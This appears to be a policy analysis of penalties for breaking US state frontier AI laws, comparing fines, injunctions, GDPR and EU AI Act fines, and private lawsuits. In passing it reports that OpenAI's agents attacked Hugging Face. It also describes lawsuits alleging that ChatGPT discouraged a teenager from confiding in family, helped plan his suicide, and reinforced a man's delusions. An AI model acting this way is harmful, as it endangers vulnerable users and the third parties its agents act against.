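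A state can also order a company to do something, make it give up its profits, put a monitor inside it, restrict its products or penalise its managers. The evidence on these measures is much thinner than on fines.

**Injunctions.** Besides the 24 fines, Shimshack and Ward recorded 44 less severe formal actions against the mills, mostly administrative orders, consent orders and notices of noncompliance. These had no detectable effect on violations at the mill concerned or at its neighbours. This is only a loose test of injunctions, because it mixes orders with simple notices and because a company that disobeys a court risks further punishment for contempt. But the result is consistent with Facebook's conduct after its 2012 order.

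Blundell and colleagues estimated in their draft that being a high priority violator hurts a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter would, apart from the actual fines and inspections, perhaps because the status harms the plant's standing in the community. An official measure can therefore hurt a company without taking money from it. An order seems more likely to work if, like that status, it leads to closer checks and a heavier penalty for the next violation.

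New York's legislature originally let the attorney general seek an injunction under the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS reported, but the final text from the New York State Senate omits that power. An attorney general in any of the three states who wants an injunction therefore has to use another law, as California did against OpenAI.

The EPA bases its fines on the seriousness of the violation and the money the plant saved or earned from it, so a plant that is caught should not end up ahead. Blundell and colleagues evaluated the enforcement system as a whole, so their figures do not show how much recovering the gain contributes. The state AI laws tell courts to consider severity but do not mention the company's gain. Even if a court considered the gain, it could not recover more than the cap of $1 million or $3 million per violation.

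The closest equivalent to an outside monitor in the state laws is the yearly audit in Illinois. Facebook's assessor missed or tolerated years of violations, but one case cannot show how often monitors prevent them. The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues supports consistent inspections, especially if the inspectors also advise the industry on how to comply. An auditor who visits once a year could do some of this.

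New York requires large frontier developers to share the cost of running the office that administers its act. This money could pay for the technical staff that California may lack. The office can also make rules that require more reporting, including about what happened after an incident. However, only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million and $3 million penalties, and the law does not make developers pay for the attorney general's lawyers.

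New York's ban on operating a frontier model without a current ownership statement formally restricts releases, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, which a model earning $10 million a week makes in about a minute.

A real suspension would cost a developer much more. At the same $10 million a week, it would have to last 16 weeks to cost $160 million, the penalty needed to deter the four-week early release. In the United States, only the federal proposals would let regulators block dangerous models, so there are no American cases to study. Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe measure, since it would cut off a model's customers as well as its developer.

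**Personal liability.** In the paper-mill study, employees who deliberately falsified a mill's pollution reports could go to prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign of systematic false reporting. The threat of prison may have kept the reports honest, but the evidence is indirect because every mill faced the same threat, leaving none without it for comparison. If the threat did work, California's approach lacks an important deterrent, because the state also relies on companies to report their own incidents but penalizes only the company for a false or missing report.

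### Applying the evidence to a few very large developers

The finding most likely to apply to frontier AI is that companies learn from penalties imposed on others. There are only a few large frontier developers, and their lawyers will read every case under these laws. Suppose they now estimate a 5 percent chance of being penalized for a violation, and raise that estimate to 15 percent after the first penalty under SB 53. A single case would then raise the expected penalty for one violation from $50,000 to $150,000 at every developer. That is enough to deter a company that, in the earlier estimates, would save $125,000 by leaving out required documents.

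The mills that responded to fines averaging $48,000 were presumably avoiding violations that were cheap to prevent, through better maintenance or more careful work. A fine that size would hardly affect a decision worth $40 million, and none of these studies shows companies giving up tens of millions of dollars to avoid one. The studies therefore support the capped penalties for routine duties, but provide little support for using them to stop an early release.

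A mill also could not easily hide its violations, because it had to measure its discharges every month. A developer that sees a competitor penalized for a missing document will probably check its own documents but may not become more willing to report a hidden incident. If the state bases its first case on something the company disclosed voluntarily, other developers may disclose less. An attorney general could reduce this risk by choosing a first case about concealment.

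Measuring whether the laws work will be difficult. Suppose there are ten large developers, and each has a 10 percent chance of committing a serious violation in a given year. Even if the state detected every violation, it would find none in 35 percent of years. If a penalty then cut violations by two-thirds, as it did at the mills, the state would find none in 71 percent of years. A single year without violations would therefore be weak evidence that the penalty had worked.

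Researchers will also lack a comparison group. Shimshack and Ward compared states that had recently fined a mill with states that had not, and Johnson compared workplaces on either side of a cutoff. But a developer that offers its models nationwide will be subject to all three state laws, so there will be no similar company outside them to compare it with.

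## Choosing fines scaled to revenue

A $1 million cap stays the same whether a developer earns $500 million a year or $50 billion. A revenue-scaled fine instead has a maximum set as a percentage of the company's yearly revenue, which European laws call turnover. The European Union has fined companies this way for privacy violations since May 2018 under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in August 2026 it gained the power to fine providers of AI models this way too.

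### How a European regulator sets a privacy fine

The GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaches of duties such as data security, the maximum is €10 million or 2 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For breaches of basic principles, such as the need for a legal basis to use someone's data, it is €20 million or 4 percent, again whichever is higher. In both cases, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million.

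National regulators choose the actual fine. They follow a common method from the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The board consists of those regulators, and its method has five steps:

1. The regulator identifies the conduct and decides which breaches belong together. If several breaches arise from linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest one.
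2. It chooses a starting amount, based on which maximum applies, how serious the breach is and how large the company is.
3. It raises or lowers this amount for aggravating and mitigating facts, such as earlier breaches or efforts to limit the damage.
4. It checks that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. It asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it if not.

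The starting amount depends most on how serious the breach is. It is up to 10 percent of the maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10 to 20 percent for medium, and 20 to 100 percent for high. As an example of low seriousness, the board describes an online shop that is up to three months late in answering 5 percent of its customers' requests for their data. Its examples of high seriousness include a telephone company that passes the numbers of its 4 million customers to telemarketers against the advice of its own data protection officer.

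Companies with turnover below €500 million can receive a reduction. In the board's example, a dating start-up with turnover of €500,000 sells sensitive data. The breach is serious enough for the fine to start at €4 million or more, but the regulator reduces it to 0.25 percent of that amount, or as little as €10,000. Larger companies get no such reduction, because the percentage already reflects their size.

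Suppose a social media company with turnover of €10 billion sells users' health data without their consent and earns €50 million from it. The maximum fine, 4 percent of turnover, is €400 million. The breach is highly serious, so the starting amount lies between €80 million and €400 million, and the regulator chooses €120 million. It adds €50 million for the profit and subtracts €10 million because the company warned its users quickly. The fine is €160 million, which is below the maximum.

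In the fifth step, the regulator can apply what the board calls a deterrence multiplier. The board accepts that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size, which is the reasoning behind the deterrence condition. If the regulator thinks it catches only a quarter of such violations, the fine must exceed €200 million to deter a violation that gains the firm €50 million, so the regulator would have to multiply the €160 million by more than 1.25. The state frontier AI laws do not allow such an adjustment once a penalty reaches the cap.

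The method still gives regulators wide discretion. In this example, the highest possible starting amount is five times the lowest, and the board stresses that its figures are not fixed amounts. A company can therefore estimate the maximum fine fairly precisely but can only guess at the fine it would actually receive.

### What regulators have imposed

Meta received the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion, in May 2023 for sending European users' Facebook data to the United States. The company's 2022 revenue was about $117 billion, so the legal maximum was roughly €4.4 billion, and the fine was about 27 percent of the maximum. The largest fines since then are TikTok's €530 million in 2025 and Google's €403 million in September 2026.

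The table below compares five large fines. The second column uses the parent company's worldwide revenue in the year before the decision. It omits TikTok because its parent, ByteDance, is private and does not publish full accounts.

| Fine | Share of the 4% maximum | Time from start of inquiry to decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, €746 million (2021) | 6% | About 2 years | Annulled in March 2026 |
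| WhatsApp, €225 million (2021) | 7% | 2 years 8 months | Still in court |
| Meta, €1.2 billion (2023) | 27% | 2 years 9 months | Under appeal |
| TikTok, €530 million (2025) | – | 3 years 7 months | Upheld by Ireland's High Court in June 2026 |
| Google, €403 million (2026) | 3% | 6 years 7 months | Challenged in November 2026 |

The Google case shows how far a fine can fall below the maximum. The Data Protection Commission (2026), Ireland's privacy regulator, found that Google had unlawfully processed people's location data, kept it too long and failed to explain what it was doing. According to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026), the €403 million total consists of eight separate fines. Together they come to about 3 percent of the maximum, which would be a typical starting amount for a minor breach.

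By March 2026 European regulators had imposed at least 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion, according to the law firm CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). The ten largest made up more than two-thirds of the total. The other 2,675 averaged about €710,000, less than California's $1 million cap. Most were against companies much smaller than a frontier AI developer, but they show that a high maximum does not make every fine very large.

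### Ireland's regulator and the unpaid fines

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn all chose Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases. It imposed nine of the ten largest fines that CMS lists.

Regulators in other countries can object to a lead regulator's draft decisions, and the European board settles the dispute if they cannot agree. In the 2023 Meta case, the Irish regulator had proposed to suspend the data transfers without a fine, and the board required one. The board's intervention also led to a higher fine for WhatsApp. This process protects other countries from a lenient lead regulator, but it gives companies a second decision to challenge. WhatsApp argued that it could sue the board directly, and the Court of Justice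 of the European Union agreed in February in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), sending the case back to a lower court. The inquiry began in December 2018 (The Irish Times, *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, 2026), so the dispute has lasted almost eight years.

Irish law adds a further delay, because a company does not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and an appeal postpones that confirmation. By September 2026 the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.4 percent (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). Of the €1.55 billion it imposed in 2023, it had collected €815,000 by January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

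According to the Data Protection Commission's list of fines, Slane Credit Union has paid its €5,000 fine and the charity MOVE Ireland has paid €1,500. Among large technology companies, Meta has paid one fine of €17 million and Twitter has paid one of €450,000. Every other fine on a large technology company was awaiting an appeal in April 2026. Small organisations have little reason to spend more on lawyers than they owe, whereas a company facing a €1 billion fine can profitably spend tens of millions on an appeal with even a modest chance of success.

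More of the fines behind the 0.4 percent figure may still be paid, because most of the appeals are undecided. Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine in June 2026, but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). Meta's Irish subsidiary has set aside €4 billion for data protection fines (The Irish Times (2026), in *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*). That is more than the roughly €2.8 billion in fines on Meta and WhatsApp under appeal in April, so the company evidently expects to pay at least some of them.

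Delay and uncertainty still make the fines much less costly than they look. Suppose a company has a 50 percent chance of overturning a €1.2 billion fine, pays five years after the decision if it loses, and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. On the day of the decision, the fine is equivalent to a guaranteed, immediate payment of about €370 million. If the case took three years to reach a decision, the fine was equivalent to about €280 million when the inquiry began.

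Luxembourg's case against Amazon ended even worse for the regulator. The country's privacy authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over its targeted advertising, after an investigation that Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, dates to 2019. An appeal court annulled the fine in March 2026 and told the CNPD to reassess the case (Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026)). The CNPD (2026) explains that the Court of Justice had developed its case law after the CNPD's decision, so the CNPD had to examine whether Amazon had been negligent. The appeal court agreed with nearly all of the CNPD's findings about the violations.

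### Whether the fines changed what companies do

Researchers have studied the size of GDPR fines more than their effects. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines were the most common subject of empirical research on enforcement. But many of the studies compare countries' fines for similar violations or use machine learning to predict the amounts. Ceross instead interviewed case officers at the British privacy regulator, who said that limited resources affected which cases they chose. The office also preferred cooperation to confrontation.

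*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) tests whether visits to websites changed after France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019. It uses about 183,000 weekly observations from the 83 weeks after the GDPR took effect. Web use changed after the fine, but no differently in France than in the rest of the EU. News of the fine may have made people or websites across Europe take the law more seriously, but the change could equally have continued an existing trend. The study covers one fine and measures how much people used websites, not what companies did with their data.

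Measuring the effect through share prices would be difficult. Meta was worth more than $600 billion when it received its €1.2 billion fine, so the fine was about 0.2 percent of its market value, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements. Investors had probably also expected some penalty, as they had before Facebook's American settlement in 2019.

The Amazon case offers more direct evidence about a company's conduct. The CNPD had fined Amazon and ordered it to change its advertising practices, and the appeal court noted that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing. The regulator therefore got the change it wanted without collecting any money. The threat of the fine and Amazon's wish to look cooperative in court may each have helped. An order that takes effect sooner than a fine can matter more to the people the law protects. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data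 protection fines effective?* mentions Vodafone as a company that sometimes cooperates, improves its procedures and pays. Such cases show that fines can accompany better practice, but without similar companies that faced no fine, they can't show how much of the improvement the fines caused.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. If OpenAI's revenue held steady at $10 billion a quarter, its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's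 cap.

The EU can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, even if the provider has broken no other rule (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This helps regulators prove violations. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack with little more than public information and redacted messages. In the EU, a company that did this might face a large fine for the answers alone.

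The Commission has begun with formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in Europe. Providers whose models pose a systemic risk, the category closest to frontier models, received additional questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September. The Commission's AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

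On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that publicly raising a recall over specific incidents is new for the Commission. A recall would probably worry a developer more than most fines, because it would immediately stop European sales of the model.

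Like California, the Commission may lack the staff to notice violations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

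If the Commission worked at the speed of the privacy cases in the table, its first large fine would come between 2028 and 2033. But it has some advantages over the Irish regulator. It doesn't have to negotiate its decisions with national authorities, and an appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend them. In competition cases, companies that appeal normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. However, to impose a fine under the AI Act, the Commission will have to prove that the violation was intentional or negligent, which Luxembourg's regulator had not examined in Amazon's case.

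### Growth, gain and harm

The main advantage of a revenue-scaled fine is that legislators don't have to keep raising the maximum, because 3 percent of revenue grows with the company while a fixed $1 million cap matters less as the company grows. The GDPR bases the maximum on turnover in the year before the regulator's decision, not the year before the violation. If a company's revenue doubles every year and the case takes three years, the maximum is eight times as high by the end, which partly makes up for the delay.

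Revenue is a poor measure of what a company gains from a violation. Suppose OpenAI and Alphabet each release a model four weeks early, in breach of their own safety frameworks, and each gains $40 million. If the chance of being penalised is 25 percent, the penalty must exceed $160 million to deter either company. A cap of 3 percent of revenue would allow a maximum fine of $1.2 billion for OpenAI and about $12 billion for Alphabet. Alphabet's maximum is that high mostly because of its advertising business, which has nothing to do with the violation.

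Revenue is an even worse measure of harm. A fine scaled to revenue could be larger for a giant that forgot to publish a page than for a small developer whose model helped someone build a weapon. A company might also have raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, so its fine would be close to zero. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this problem by tying penalties to the cost of developing the model.

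The usual reply is that revenue determines only the maximum, while the regulator considers gain and harm when it sets the fine. This works if the regulator does consider them. According to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022), Germany's privacy authorities adopted a model in 2019 that relied heavily on turnover, and a German court criticised it the following year. The Bonn court cut a €9.55 million fine on the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000. The European Data Protection Board's later method gives more weight to the seriousness of the violation, though it still starts from a percentage of turnover for large companies.

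An unnecessarily high maximum fine does little harm when the duty is clear, because a developer that complies pays no fine. The mismatch between revenue and gain matters more when the duty is vague, because a company with high revenue might pay an enormous fine for an honest misunderstanding.

A high maximum also does little if regulators stay far below it. If a regulator fined OpenAI about 3 percent of the maximum, the same share as Google's latest GDPR fine, the company would pay around $36 million. That is 12 times New York's higher cap but still too little to deter the early release. At the 27 percent that Meta faced in 2023, the fine would be about $324 million, which is more than enough. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how much of the maximum firms expect the regulator to impose. A statute could narrow the range of possible fines by setting a minimum for concealed or deliberate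 violations, which the GDPR does not do.

### Constitutional limits on excessive fines

American courts can strike down a fine that a statute allows. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the ban applies to the states as well as the federal government. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence.

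Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the report the law required. The money was lawfully his, and the Court refused to let the government take all of it, partly because his failure to report it had caused little harm. An AI developer fined $1 billion for a late incident report could similarly argue that the fine was excessive because the delay caused little harm. The state would answer that such reports exist to prevent catastrophes and that the company had hidden a real danger.

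In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, California's Supreme Court listed four things to consider when judging whether a fine is excessive: how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what similar statutes impose, and whether the defendant can pay. Considering ability to pay favours a revenue-scaled fine. The comparison with similar statutes could count against the first state to adopt one, because those statutes cap fines at $1 million or $3 million.

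These limits apply to the fine a court imposes, not to the theoretical maximum. A state can therefore reduce the risk by requiring courts to explain how the amount follows from the violation. The European method helps because each step produces reasons that an appeal court can check. But the Amazon case shows that one missing step can undo a fine after years of work.

### How a state could write the clause

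A state could replace its cap with a provision such as "The total penalty for a violation and all related violations shall not exceed 2 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue, including affiliates, in the fiscal year before judgment." A developer with revenue just above $500 million, the minimum to count as a large frontier developer, would face a maximum penalty of about $10 million, the original cap in SB 53. The maximum for a company with revenue of $40 billion would be $800 million.

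Applying a single limit to all related violations would settle much of the uncertainty about how to count them. A court would no longer have to decide whether a missing report was one violation or 100, because the total fine could not exceed 2 percent either way. It would still have to decide which violations were related, and European regulators have needed detailed guidance on that.

The clause would also have to define revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently, so the same business could produce different maximum fines. The European board takes revenue from the group's consolidated accounts, after subtracting rebates and sales taxes. Using that method would not remove the difference, so the state would also have to specify how to count sales through partners.

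If every state adopted such a clause, one missing transparency report could break every state's law at once, and fifty fines of 2 percent each could add up to an entire year's revenue. A state could avoid this by subtracting penalties already paid elsewhere for the same conduct. It could also base the percentage on sales to its own residents. That would answer the objection that it is punishing business done in other states, but the maximum fine would be much lower.

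A state that copied only the percentage could repeat Ireland's difficulty in collecting fines. To avoid this, it could require a company that appeals to deposit the money or provide a bank guarantee, and charge interest from the date of the judgment. A rate well below the 15 percent a year that Meta faces in New Mexico would still remove most of the profit from delay, without making it too expensive to challenge a penalty the company has good reason to think is wrong.

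## Choosing private lawsuits

A revenue-scaled fine depends on a public body to notice the violation and act on it, however high the maximum fine is. A private right of action lets people outside government sue as well. Legislators often combine it with statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss.

### What private plaintiffs add

Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which is a share of what the client wins, so they have a reason to look for cases the state doesn't have time to pursue. Landes and Posner (1974) point out in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that a private enforcer can raise money for any case that should earn more than it costs, whereas an agency must stay within its budget. Victims may also know things nobody else does, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

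The invented stage values used earlier to estimate the penalty probability give a rough idea of how much private lawsuits could add. Suppose private plaintiffs raise the chance that someone pursues a known violation to 90 percent, and nothing else changes.

| Violation | Penalty probability, attorney general alone | Penalty probability with private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing public document | 36% | 66% |
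| Broken framework promise that shows in a model report | 11% | 26% |
| Unreported internal incident | 6% | 8% |
| False risk assessment | 4% | 6% |

Private lawsuits raise the probability of enforcement most for violations that outsiders can already see. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could sue over a missing document instead of filing a complaint that the attorney general might not read. The probability barely changes for hidden incidents, because the main obstacle is noticing them. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a lawsuit has begun, but they need to suspect something specific before they can start one.

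### Why there can be too many cases or too few

In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms enforce most laws and keep the fines. Landes and Posner replied that such firms would enforce too much. In their model, firms enter the business until the fines they collect only just cover their costs:

f × A = r × R

Here f is the fine, A is the number of offenders convicted, R is the amount of labour and other resources the firms use, and r is the price per unit of R. If the legislature raises f, each conviction is worth more, so firms spend more on catching each offender and the probability of a penalty rises.

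Private enforcement defeats the purpose of Becker's high fines, which is to let the state spend less on catching offenders. If the state raised a fine from $4,000 to $10,000, private enforcers would have a reason to catch more offenders. Landes and Posner think this explains why legislatures keep agencies' budgets below the level that would bring in the most money, and why the American tax authority at the time paid informers no more than 10 percent of the extra tax it collected.

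Landes and Posner also worry about laws that forbid more than legislators intended. Building inspectors ignore trivial breaches of the building code, but a private enforcer would sue over any breach if the suit was profitable. Requiring unsuccessful plaintiffs to pay the defendant's costs doesn't help, because a plaintiff who sued over a trivial but genuine violation would win. An AI developer could be sued for publishing its framework a day late. But an agency that can overlook trivial violations can also overlook serious ones by its political friends, and Landes and Posner concede that private enforcement would remove this danger.

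Their theory predicts too much enforcement when fines are high. A private right of action with a $1 million cap could produce too little. If a complicated case costs $3 million and the plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of winning, no profit-seeking lawyer will take it unless a win would bring in at least $7.5 million. Lawyers would sue over missing documents, which are easy to prove, and not over false risk assessments.

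*The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) gives a more general reason to expect the wrong number of lawsuits. Plaintiffs ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which leads to too many suits, but they also ignore how their suit affects other companies' behavior, which leads to too few.

Suppose a user loses $50,000 because of a model's error, spends $20,000 on lawyers and wins the full amount, while the company spends $30,000 on its defence. The user comes out ahead by suing. But if the company could not reasonably have prevented the error, the two sides have spent $50,000 on legal costs to transfer $50,000 between them. Suppose instead that a flaw costs a million users $20 each, and the company could fix it for $100,000. Nobody hires a lawyer to recover $20, so the company has little reason to fix the flaw, even though it causes $20 million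 of losses.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims, solves the second problem by pooling the small losses. But no member has enough at stake to supervise the lawyer. Landes and Posner note that the lawyer and the company can both gain from a settlement with low damages and a high fee.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both forbid companies from collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and face geometry, without consent. In Illinois, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* sets statutory damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and also allows for legal fees and injunctions. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or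 Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*.

Both laws led to large payments over Tag Suggestions, a product Facebook introduced in 2011 that used facial recognition to suggest the names of people in photographs.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Users, in a class action | The attorney general |
| Year of the suit | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million (2021) | $1.4 billion over five years (2024) |
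| Settlement per state resident | About $51 | About $45 |
| Who received the money | Users who filed a claim | The state |
| Lawyers' fees | $97.5 million (15%) | About $140 million (10%) |

The Illinois case began seven years before Texas sued Meta. Texas had its law by 2009, but the Texas Attorney General calls the suit against Meta the first brought under it. The Texas Lawbook reports that Texas sued shortly after the Illinois settlement. The state's lawyers could therefore build on facts and arguments that private plaintiffs had spent years developing, so the $1.4 billion is not purely a result of public enforcement.

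The judge in the Illinois case, James Donato, had rejected an earlier settlement of $550 million as too low. According to Midpage's (2021) summary of his order approving the larger settlement, about 1.57 million people, or 22 percent of those eligible, filed valid claims. That implies a class of about 7 million, so Facebook's maximum liability was roughly $7 billion if it had been negligent and $35 billion if it had been reckless. Some class members objected that the settlement undervalued these damages. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that each claimant would receive at least $345 and that Donato called the settlement a "landmark result".

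### What changed at the companies

The settlement of the private Illinois lawsuit required Facebook to turn facial recognition off by default and delete the face data of people who had not agreed to it or no longer used their accounts. This requirement is good evidence that the lawsuit caused the change in the default. Facebook also discontinued Tag Suggestions in 2021, but the reasons are less clear because the FTC's 2019 case against the company had also covered facial recognition.

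Texas filed its suit in 2022, too late to have caused either change. Likewise, when Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, it said the claims concerned "product policies we have long since changed" (Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025)). The payments may deter future violations, but they came after the old ones had ended.

The Texas law may have had some effect before anyone enforced it. In 2018 Google denied people in Illinois and Texas a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, apparently because of those states' biometric laws. Plaintiffs were already suing in Illinois, but Texas had not yet brought a case. The potential penalty of $25,000 per violation may have been enough to worry Google's lawyers.

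### The White Castle ruling and the 2024 amendment

The hamburger chain White Castle required workers to scan their fingerprints to use its computers and see their pay records. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion. The court replied that the legislature should deal with excessive awards, as Business Law Today's *That’s a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* reports.

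The court also said that damages under the Illinois act are discretionary, so a trial judge can choose an amount that compensates the workers and deters future violations without destroying the business (Crowell & Moring, 2023). This discretion made a $17 billion award very unlikely, but a company negotiating a settlement could not be sure what amount a judge would choose.

In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that each person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. If all 9,500 workers won, White Castle would owe $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for recklessness. The amendment cut the potential total by more than 99 percent by changing how violations are counted, without changing the amount owed for each one.

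A federal appeals court decided in April 2026 that the amendment also applies to cases pending when it passed (Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) estimates that the ruling could save companies millions or even billions of dollars.

### What the Texas settlements imply for agency-only enforcement

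Texas shows that a public body can obtain a very large sum without any private right of action. At $25,000 each, 56,000 violations add up to $1.4 billion, and Facebook had scanned the faces of millions of Texans. Google paid Texas more than three times the $391 million it had agreed to pay a coalition of 40 states in 2022 over location tracking. Mealey's *Texas Settles Google Privacy Suits For More Than $1.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Google settled even though an appeals court had dismissed Texas's own location-tracking claims.

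The attorney general, Ken Paxton, hired two private firms for the Meta case on a contingency fee instead of using his own staff. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that one firm billed about 28,000 hours and the other about half as many. The total is roughly 21 years of work for one full-time lawyer. If a state lawyer costs $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the same hours would have cost Texas about $6 million. However, the firms would have received nothing if the state had lost, and Texas might not have been able to spare the lawyers.

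Paxton adopted this method late. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office's work to private lawyers* (2025) reports that he signed only nine contracts with outside lawyers through 2019, none of them for a contingency fee. A law that only one official can enforce may therefore have little effect for a decade and then become very expensive to break.

Other states use contingency lawyers too. The privacy lawyer Marc Zwillinger argues in Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* that public and private cases, which companies once treated differently, are becoming the same.

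Penalties under the frontier AI laws are too small to attract such law firms. For the three missing risk summaries in the earlier example, California could collect at most $3 million if a court counted by model. A 10 percent fee would be $300,000, enough to pay one lawyer for a year. The success of agency-only enforcement in Texas therefore supports setting a high total penalty, but gives little reason to think a low one would work.

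### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest private recovery from an AI developer so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who sued in 2024 over its downloading of their books from pirate libraries. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to the settlement that September, which also required it to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

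American copyright law sets statutory damages of at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic would have owed between $360 million and $72 billion if it had lost on all of them. It paid about $3,000 per work. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in the full settlement amount in about eight days, but it was a far smaller company when it agreed to pay.

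The settlement is 1,500 times California's cap for one safety violation. Several features of copyright made it possible:

- each book had an owner who could sue;
- the downloaded files proved what the company had copied;
- the law set a price per book, so nobody had to show how many sales each author had lost.

An unreported incident or a skipped safety test usually has none of these features.

### Wrongful-death and injury suits against OpenAI

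People who say that ChatGPT hurt them or their relatives are suing OpenAI under ordinary law. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI had replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with an instruction to continue them. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use. The parents' law firm, Edelson PC, also represented the users in the Illinois case against Facebook.

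Two Tech Justice Law suits from 2026 concern people who survived. In *Lines v. OpenAI*, a 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a 55-year-old pastor says that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner instead of seeing a doctor. He then almost died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

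All three complaints demand a jury trial in San Francisco Superior Court and also name Sam Altman as a defendant. The plaintiffs want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards. Their claims are still allegations.

The three suits are relevant to safety rules because each blames a rushed release. According to the Lines complaint, Altman overruled his safety team and OpenAI compressed months of testing of GPT-4o into one week. This resembles the earlier example of a company that gains $40 million by breaking its framework to release a model four weeks early. Three jury awards of $20 million each would exceed that gain. But plaintiffs can sue over rushed testing only if the model then hurts someone, and they must prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. The company would keep its $40 million if the model hurt no one or if plaintiffs couldn't prove this.

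### Where private suits fail for safety rules

A violation of the frontier AI laws usually occurs long before anyone is harmed. If a developer hides a loss of control that injured nobody, the case has no obvious plaintiff. A legislature could give someone the right to sue, such as any user of the model or any resident of the state, but federal courts might refuse to hear their cases.
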